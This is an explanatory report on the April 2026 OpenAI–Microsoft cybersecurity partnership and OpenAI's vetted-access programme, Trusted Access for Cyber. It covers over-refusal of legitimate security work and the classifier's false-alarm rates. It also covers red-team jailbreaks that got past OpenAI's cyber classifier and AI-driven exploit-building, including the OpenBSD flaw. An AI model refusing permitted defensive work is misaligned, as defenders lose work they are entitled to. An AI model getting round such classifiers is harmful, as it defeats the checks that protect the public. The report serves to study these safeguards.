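# The April 2026 cybersecurity partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft

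## Why AI models refuse security work, and what already tied Microsoft to OpenAI

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a cybersecurity partnership. OpenAI would give Microsoft its most capable models for security work through Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a programme that offers vetted defenders models that refuse fewer security requests. Microsoft's cybersecurity team would help protect OpenAI's models, its infrastructure and the two companies' shared customers. Microsoft already owned about a quarter of OpenAI and had a licence to its models. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse some security work, including legitimate work, and what TAC added to the companies' existing ties depends on why they refuse it.

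### A flaw from discovery to fix

Suppose a small company sells medical clinics a booking program that patients use to upload referral letters. The programmer reserved room for a 255-character file name but forgot to check the length, so a longer name spills into neighbouring memory. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use.

A security researcher finds the flaw and builds a file whose overlong name makes the server run a command of her choosing. She tries it against a copy of the program on her own laptop. Her file is an exploit, an input that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something it should not. It is also a proof of concept, because it only prints the computer's name to show that the flaw is real. The flaw is a zero-day because the booking company doesn't know about it yet and has had zero days to fix it. If a thief had found it first,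 the clinics would have had no fix to install.

She writes to the company privately, and they agree that she will publish nothing until a fix is ready or ninety days have passed, an arrangement called coordinated disclosure. Along the way, the flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. In *What is CVE?*, CERT/CC advises finders to ask the software's maker for the number if the maker is authorised to assign one, and otherwise to ask MITRE, the American non-profit that operates the catalogue. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the organisation that assigns the number should ideally publish the record as part of the first public disclosure.

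The company writes the missing length check and sends it out as a patch. The clinics remain exposed until they install it. An attacker can now read the CVE record, compare the old code with the new, and write an exploit that works on any clinic that hasn't updated.

### The dual-use problem

An AI model could have helped the researcher find the missing check and build the proof of concept, and helped the company write the patch and confirm that the exploit no longer worked. A thief would want much of the same help. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that attack and defence often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, which security professionals call dual-use.

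OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who means to patch the code or from someone looking for a way into a system that runs it. The researcher, an engineer at the booking company and a thief with a copy of the source code could all paste in the same files and type the same sentence. The word "my" is only a claim, which the thief can also make. The correct answer for all three is the line where the length check is missing. They differ in what they will do next and in whether the target's owner has agreed to it, but a model can't determine either from the text. A longer prompt helps little, since an attacker can also type "I have permission to test this system".

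Some requests do give themselves away. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, sorts security requests by how much harm they could do:

- *Low-risk dual use* covers legitimate or educational help that could plausibly support an attack if someone misused it.
- *High-risk dual use* covers complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by an AI agent working on its own, and large-scale scanning, so long as nobody steals or destroys anything.
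- *Harmful actions* include working malware, credential theft and data theft against systems that belong to somebody else.

Even this scheme depends on facts outside the conversation. The researcher's exploit is dual-use while she runs it on her laptop, but it becomes a harmful action if she runs the same code against a clinic that never agreed to a test.

### Trained refusals and outside classifiers

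OpenAI stops requests both through the model's training and outside the model. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to decline or de-escalate harmful actions and to "safe-complete" high-risk dual-use requests, which means giving the most helpful answer it can while leaving out the dangerous part. The system card is not quite consistent on this, because elsewhere it describes training the model simply to complete dual-use requests, and to use refusals and safe completions for unauthorised destructive actions. Because this behaviour is trained into the model, changing it generally requires further training or a different model.

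The classifier is an automated filter, separate from the model, that reads the traffic. The GPT-5.3-Codex version works in two steps. A fast model checks whether text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns it to one of the categories above, which determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI also uses the results to send some risky traffic to a less capable model, to keep a running record of each account's behaviour and to select cases for human review. It can adjust all of this for one customer without changing the model.

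A user can often tell whether the classifier or the model itself has intervened. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows two possible results of asking the ordinary GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a published flaw in React Server Components, a common building block of websites. In one, the classifier flags the chat for possible cybersecurity risk and the user sees a notice saying so. In the other, the model declines to write the exploit and offers a version scanner or rules for searching logs instead. Programs that use the models through OpenAI's API can receive an error code when the classifier intervenes. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access after repeated flags, unless it labels its traffic so that OpenAI can identify the user responsible.

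The distinction matters because the access tiers relax different layers. As OpenAI described the arrangement in May 2026, an approved defender using GPT-5.5 through TAC met fewer classifier-based refusals. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available to fewer people, mainly to refuse less security work, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. An approved defender's request may therefore pass the classifier and still be refused by the model.

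OpenAI tested the reasoning classifier's accuracy on deliberately hard cases that human experts had labelled. These were attacks that had fooled an earlier version and requests near the border between low and high risk.

| What the classifier read | Share of restricted cases it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

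On these cases, the classifier should have let through roughly three in five of the prompts it flagged and three in four of the answers it flagged. These rates do not carry over to everyday traffic, where most cases are easier but truly restricted ones are also rarer. OpenAI tuned the system to catch as much dangerous material as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block low-risk work.

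The classifier also failed to block some forbidden content. OpenAI hired testers to attack it, and in 1,375 hours they found six complete "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that got forbidden output in all six test cases. In a separate exercise, testers documented 132 instances where the classifier failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built its own jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. Given up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

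OpenAI has since strengthened both layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, then close to release, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But even a better filter can use only the information in the text, so tightening it to stop more attackers also blocks more defenders. Vetting adds evidence about who is asking, which is why OpenAI paired its February 2026 safeguards with TAC from the first day.

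### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI uses its own rules, first published in December 2023, to decide how strict these safeguards must be. The version in force when TAC began, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity.

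A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". That includes automating either a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must secure such a model against theft and may not release it until the safeguards against misuse are good enough.

A model reaches Critical, the higher rating, if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Under the framework, the obligations for this rating begin during development, when OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

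On 5 February 2026, the day OpenAI launched TAC, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. This was a precaution. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. OpenAI did not consider this proof of High capability, because the simulated network was tidier than a real one and had no defenders watching it, but the company could no longer rule it out. Scores on hacking puzzles had risen quickly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to OpenAI. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model with a Critical rating.

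*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and too focused on automation, since AI might make human attackers far more effective well before it could replace them. The objection about automation seems right, and OpenAI has in effect conceded part of it. In December 2025, its public explanation of High included models that "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions, which is a looser test than automating them. The commentary also called the Critical threshold "extremely high", but a model reached it less than seventeen months after OpenAI published the wording.

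OpenAI's framework lists the hacking of the company's own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical model. This bears on Microsoft's side of the exchange because a company that builds such models has to defend the infrastructure where it keeps them, and Microsoft owned much of the infrastructure OpenAI used.

### The ties before April 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework*. According to Microsoft (2025), by January 2025 its contract with OpenAI let it use OpenAI's models and infrastructure technology in products such as its Copilot assistant, and OpenAI's API ran exclusively on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

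The companies rewrote these terms on 28 October 2025 and published matching summaries that day (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The API would stay exclusive to Azure until artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system as capable as people at most kinds of work, was achieved, but OpenAI could serve US national security customers from any cloud.

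Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Research meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, along with models it intends only for internal use. It did not include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft kept its rights to those after its research rights ended.

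On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) said in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive. Azure would go on hosting OpenAI's own products and all "stateless" API traffic, in which the service keeps no memory between requests. OpenAI could still buy computing power elsewhere, so Microsoft hosted much but not all of its operations. On 27 April, days after the cybersecurity exchange, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would become non-exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud.

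On paper, Microsoft had unusually deep access to OpenAI's technology before it joined TAC. It had rights to the weights and the fine-tuning code, but it is unclear whether the contract allowed it to run a model without OpenAI's classifier or train a more permissive version for its own security staff. The published terms are a summary, and they mention "safety guardrails" only for models that come after AGI. They also don't specify whether a restricted security model counts as a licensed model from its first day, or as research until OpenAI releases it more widely.

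## December 2025 to mid-April 2026: OpenAI builds a vetted-access programme

### From a warning to a programme

On 10 December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach High cyber capability and said it was already planning as though each new one could. It promised a trusted access programme that would give people working on cyber defence tiered access to enhanced capabilities. It had not decided which capabilities to offer everyone and which to restrict to certain tiers. It did not expect vetting to be enough by itself and planned to keep its other safeguards.

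Eight days later, in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), OpenAI announced a small invitation-only pilot. To join, individuals needed a track record of responsible disclosure, and organisations needed a clear professional reason. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions could hinder security teams that imitate known attackers, analyse malware or stress-test critical infrastructure.

The same announcement included a case that shows why such people wanted fewer refusals, because the engineer involved did what an attacker would have done until he reported the flaws he found. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, was using an earlier OpenAI model to study a published flaw in React. He first asked the model to read the patch and work out what it fixed, but this failed even after many attempts. He then walked the model through setting up a test copy, looking for places to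 attack it and fuzzing it, which means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. Within a week this turned up previously unknown flaws, which he reported to the React team.

TAC opened on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes three ways for users of OpenAI's coding tool to get access. An individual could verify their identity on the ChatGPT website. A company could ask its OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to a separate programme, which remained invitation-only.

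Individuals had to submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The photo is evidence of a person's identity but only weak evidence of their intentions. The thief with a copy of the booking program could pass with a genuine passport, but he would then have attached his real name to everything he typed. This probably deters more attackers than it catches.

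OpenAI still prohibited approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing. The classifier could wrongly flag requests from defenders without approval. Vaughan advised them to report false alarms through the tool's feedback command and to check which model had answered, since OpenAI might have sent the request to a weaker one.

OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which began in 2023. The credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models, were meant for teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure.

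OpenAI reasoned in part that many providers would soon offer models with similar skills, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's filters. If so, defenders had limited time to get ahead. Two months later, a competitor made the same argument for a much tighter restriction.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but would let selected organisations use it for defence under the name Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit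 that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, ten times OpenAI's grant commitment, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described the method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check them. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the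 model had ranked most likely to contain bugs. A final copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

Their main example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can acknowledge the pieces that have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. The positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap round to zero, like a car's odometer, so an attacker who set the start far enough away could make it seem to lie both before the gap and after everything acknowledged so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

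The larger change was in building exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 reached level three once and got no higher. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

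Some of the finds were less dangerous. Carlini and colleagues thought a much-publicised 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. The model also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that separates customers on a shared cloud server.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic would not describe those. For some of them, it published a cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint of a document. The hash lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that its contents are correct. The count of "thousands" was also partly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

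### The dispute over whether the ability was new

The best outside evidence that month came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested models on hacking tasks since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran the model on a simulated company network where a full takeover requires 32 steps, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

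This is evidence of a real but limited advance. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On a second simulated network, based on industrial systems, the model got stuck in the office section and never reached the machinery.

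Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI-based bug hunting, raised a challenge in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. One flaw, in another operating system called FreeBSD, gives an attacker complete control of the machine. All eight models tested on it found it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic planned to charge $25 for the same amount of input to Mythos Preview. The FreeBSD flaw lets data overrun the space reserved for it, much like the overlong file name in the booking program. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and the models' results on it differed.

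After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on the code before and after the repair. They found the real flaw every time, but they also reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs.

| Model | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw | False alarms on repaired FreeBSD code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 0 of 3 |
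| Kimi K2 | A- | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B- | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 3 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 1 of 3 |

Most of these models would have given much the same answer about code without the FreeBSD flaw, so their finding it means little. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is the exception and the best evidence for Fort's case.

The other weakness is that the models were given code already cut out of the larger codebase. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online forum discussion, one commenter compared this to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. He argued that a well-built system around the model can narrow down the code, and that this system matters more than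 the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it had an interest in this conclusion, though it had also reported 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by working this way.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered AISLE's work alongside a second replication, by Vidoc Security, which used stronger models that were already on sale. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in none. Both models found another flaw, which let a forged security certificate pass as genuine, in every run. The Decoder also relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back until it had enough computing power to serve customers, which would mean that danger was not the only reason for the restriction.

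Neither replication did much to test exploit-building. Fort did ask his models how they would fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into the roughly 304 bytes that the FreeBSD flaw allows. Mythos Preview had split the attack across 15 network requests. No other model proposed that, and although several suggested alternatives that looked plausible, nobody ran them. Yet *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained in May that exploit-building was what had worried Anthropic most, so the two sides were largely arguing about different skills.

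In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos Preview flagged sound code as vulnerable. Anthropic could partly answer this for memory errors like the one in OpenBSD, because an automatic tool can confirm whether the program misbehaves, and Carlini and colleagues had met no false alarms in FFmpeg. That does not cover logic flaws, such as the forged certificate, which cause no crash. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, doubted in an interview with Fortune (2026) that finding more flaws mattered most. His doubt was reasonable, since over 99% of the flaws Anthropic itself had found were still unpatched.

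By June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the model's ability to find flaws was new. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

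The Institute's April result also turned out to be an underestimate. In May it tested a newer version, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI identifies this version as the one that Glasswing members had been using since 7 April. A month after the release, Reuters judged that fears of a dramatic surge in hacking looked overstated (*Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, 2026). These findings are broadly compatible. The model could do something new, but only vetted organisations had it during that month, so the month is weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had.

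### GPT-5.4-Cyber

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI also added tiers to TAC, the highest of which would get the new model. It set a target of thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams for the whole programme. Willison called the model "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". That may explain the timing, but OpenAI had promised the tiers in December.

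The main new ability was binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Customers usually receive only the instructions. In the booking example, a security consultant for one of the clinics has no source code to search for the missing length check. With GPT-5.4-Cyber, she could search the installed program instead, or examine a suspicious file for malware. With the same help, a thief would not need to steal the source code first, which is a good reason to ask who is using the model.

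Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, because of how capable it was. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of a model the public could already use, saying that the variant was more permissive. Schneier and Lie blurred this difference when they wrote that OpenAI had declared GPT-5.4-Cyber too dangerous for general release. OpenAI said that its current safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of them to suffice for its more powerful upcoming models. But it also predicted that future general models would soon outperform the best purpose-built models of the day and would need more extensive defences. If so, the distinction between open general models and restricted security models would not last long.

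OpenAI also warned that access to permissive models might come with limits where it could not see how customers used them. One such case is "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. Another is access through a third-party platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose. Security teams have good reasons to want both, since their prompts may describe unpatched flaws that attackers could exploit. OpenAI named no platforms, but the description fits Microsoft's Azure, through which many businesses bought OpenAI's models.

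### How democratic was the access?

OpenAI said three principles guided the programme. "Iterative deployment" meant releasing systems carefully, learning from their use and updating the safeguards. "Ecosystem resilience" covered grants, help for open-source projects and Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes. OpenAI said the tool had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. The third principle, "democratized access", set OpenAI apart from Anthropic, by OpenAI's own account. It meant making the tools as widely available as possible and using clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, to decide who gets them, with less and less human discretion over time.

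The lowest tier of TAC came fairly close to this. A freelance researcher with a passport could apply without an employer or an invitation and, once approved, would get fewer refusals on dual-use work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

GPT-5.4-Cyber did not meet the standard. OpenAI initially limited it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* put the first group at a few hundred users, with thousands to follow. Applicants had to complete further authentication as "legitimate cyber defenders", but OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what would qualify. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it was not "practical or appropriate to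 centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", yet it was deciding who could use this model. Willison noted that people who wanted the best tools had to fill in an extra form, and he saw no particular difference from Project Glasswing.

He was right about procedure. It is harder to say which programme reached more people, because OpenAI's had a few hundred users while Glasswing had about 50 organisations, and a single organisation could have thousands of engineers. The programmes differed more clearly in their effect on outsiders, since anyone OpenAI turned away could still use GPT-5.4 with its ordinary refusals, while anyone outside Glasswing had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also planning its own verification programme for security professionals whose work ran into the safeguards on its next public models, so the two companies were closer in method than their language suggested.

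Schneier and Lie's broader objection applies to both. A private company was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and those left waiting had no say. They worried especially about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software, because the models are weaker in these fields and few of the chosen firms make such products. An attacker with expertise in one of these fields could make up for the model's weakness. They wanted funded access for academic and specialist researchers, independent audits and compulsory publication of performance figures. OpenAI's grants partly met the first request. In an action plan a few weeks later, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest cyber capabilities to a small number of selected organisations, according to TechInformed. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in June, as it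 announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### The names of 16 April

Two days after introducing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI published the first names. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 organisations:

- *Finance:* Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank.
- *Technology and security:* Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, NVIDIA, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler.

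Nearly half of the 17 were large financial firms. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI said only that the 17 had "signed up to support these efforts", so it is unclear how many already had access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

The first recipients of the $10 million in credits that OpenAI had promised in February included four smaller firms: Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software components used in other programs, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which pair AI models with human vulnerability researchers. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation so that they could test its abilities and safeguards.

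Microsoft was not on the list, although it owned about a quarter of OpenAI and was already using Anthropic's restricted model. When it announced its own access the following week, the programme already had 17 other publicly named participants, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with Microsoft in security products.

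## 22 and 23 April 2026: what each company promised

OpenAI announced Microsoft's access on Thursday 23 April 2026, a week after naming the programme's first 17 participants. Telecom Live's *OpenAI, Microsoft expand cybersecurity partnership amid rising AI threats* traces the news to an OpenAI post on X. News reports gave the terms in only a few sentences, so their exact wording matters.

### How much help Microsoft offered

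The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reported that Microsoft was committing its "entire cybersecurity team" to protecting OpenAI's models and infrastructure and the two companies' shared customers. Windows Report's *Microsoft and OpenAI Expand Partnership to Boost AI Cybersecurity* said Microsoft would use its security teams to "help protect" all three.

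The Decoder's version can't be literally true, because Microsoft's security staff also have to defend Microsoft. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, works through thousands of them a year, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026). "Help protect" is the safer reading, and it leaves OpenAI responsible for its own security. But it is a weak commitment, because a few engineers on call would satisfy it.

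Protecting the models means, at a minimum, stopping outsiders from copying the weights or using a restricted model without permission. Unauthorised use was a concern at the time. Windows Report noted that a third party had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and that Anthropic was investigating.

The added benefit of protecting the infrastructure is harder to judge, because Microsoft owned much of it. Microsoft had to secure the Azure data centres that ran OpenAI's models with or without the partnership. The promise would add more if Microsoft also helped protect what OpenAI ran itself, such as staff accounts and internal code, or the computing power OpenAI rented from other companies. Neither news report specifies whether the promise covered these.

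The same problem arises with shared customers. Suppose the company that makes the clinics' booking program also uses an OpenAI model, through Azure, to answer patients' questions. It is a customer of both companies, and Microsoft already had strong commercial reasons to keep it safe. The value of the promise depends on how much more Microsoft did than it would have done anyway, and nobody published a baseline for measuring that.

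Microsoft has confirmed only part of the partnership. In *From capability to responsibility*, a post of policy recommendations, Microsoft says it works closely with OpenAI through TAC and supports OpenAI's "scoped, early deployments for safety and security testing". It also warns that AI systems have become high-value targets that need stronger protection. The post does not mention a promise to protect OpenAI's systems in particular, so it is much better evidence for the access than for the protection.

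The companies linked the exchange to Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, its company-wide security programme, and to a wider aim of making software safer, including open-source software. Windows Report says they also planned to work with other companies on this. They did not specify a sum of money or list any projects for this aim, whereas Anthropic had stated the amount of its donations to open-source security groups two weeks earlier.

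Money matters here because a reported flaw remains a risk until someone checks the report and writes a fix. Microsoft points out that small teams or volunteers maintain much of the open-source code in critical infrastructure, and that a surge of AI-discovered flaws could overwhelm them. Microsoft already paid for some of this work through other channels, including the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund and the Linux Foundation. The companies may have meant the April exchange to build on that support, but they did not explain how.

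### Which models, and for whom

The reports also differ slightly on what OpenAI promised. The Decoder says Microsoft would receive OpenAI's "most capable models for security work", Windows Report says its most cyber-capable models, and Telecom Live says its most advanced cyber-capable models. None of the three reports names a specific model.

GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had released nine days earlier for customers in the highest tiers of TAC, is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI's most permissive model was not necessarily its most capable. In May, OpenAI wrote that it had released GPT-5.5, its smartest model so far, two weeks earlier, and that security teams were already using it through TAC. So within days of the exchange, OpenAI's strongest general model was newer than its most permissive security model. Microsoft's engineers might prefer GPT-5.5 for understanding a large body of unfamiliar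 code, but get further with GPT-5.4-Cyber when they need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

The wording could cover both, and it could also be a standing promise that applies to whatever OpenAI builds next. Access to models before their release would help Microsoft most, since it could then find and fix flaws in Windows before anyone else had the same tool. Microsoft's mention of "early deployments" hints at such access, but the phrase concerns OpenAI's own safety and security testing. Microsoft might be providing the computers for those tests without its security staff using the models on Microsoft's code.

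The Decoder and Windows Report also name the recipient only as "Microsoft", a company with several groups that could use such a model in different ways:

- MSRC could use it to check whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is.
- Product teams could scan new code for mistakes before shipping it.
- The staff who defend Microsoft's own networks could use it to attack test copies of those networks and see what breaks.

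The last group would run into refusals most often, because its job is to imitate an attacker. The product teams could probably do much of their work with an ordinary model.

### What the companies did not publish

Windows Report remarked that details were still limited. The gaps cover most of what an outsider would need to judge whether either side kept its word:

- *Money:* whether Microsoft pays for using the models, whether OpenAI pays for the security work, or whether the two cancel out.
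- *Duration:* when the exchange ends, and whether either side can leave early.
- *Staff:* how many Microsoft employees work on protecting OpenAI, and whether they do so full time.
- *Scope:* which models Microsoft gets, and which of OpenAI's systems it helps to defend.
- *Results:* any target, such as a number of flaws fixed or a time limit for responding to an intrusion, and any outside audit.
- *Findings:* whether Microsoft must share what it learns.

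The last gap is a little surprising. When OpenAI announced the first 17 participants, it said it wanted participants to "share what they discover" and help turn it into stronger protection for everyone. Microsoft makes the operating system that many of the others have to defend, so its findings would be among the most useful to share, though also among the most dangerous to share too early.

Some of these omissions are sensible, because a public list of the OpenAI systems that Microsoft defends would also show attackers which ones it doesn't. But it is hard to see how an attacker could use an end date or a price, and Microsoft had published similar details before. In October 2025, it disclosed the size of its stake in OpenAI, the dollar value of OpenAI's new cloud purchases and the years in which its various rights would end. By comparison, the April exchange looks more like a statement of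 intent than a contract, although the companies may have signed more than they published.

### Why a licensed host would still want TAC

Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran them on its own computers, so it seems odd at first that it needed a place in a vetting programme designed for customers OpenAI doesn't know.

OpenAI's documents partly explain this. In February, OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Joining TAC was the published way to get fewer refusals and, after OpenAI added the higher tiers in April, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

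OpenAI also separates buying its models from getting permission to use the permissive ones. By June, its support page *Trusted Access for Cyber* stated that "a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access" to GPT-5.5-Cyber. By November, OpenAI had extended this rule to the whole TAC programme. The rule came after the exchange, and OpenAI wrote it for ordinary customers. It may never have applied to Microsoft, whose licence is far more than an ordinary purchase. Still, the rule makes it less strange that a company with a large contract would go through TAC.

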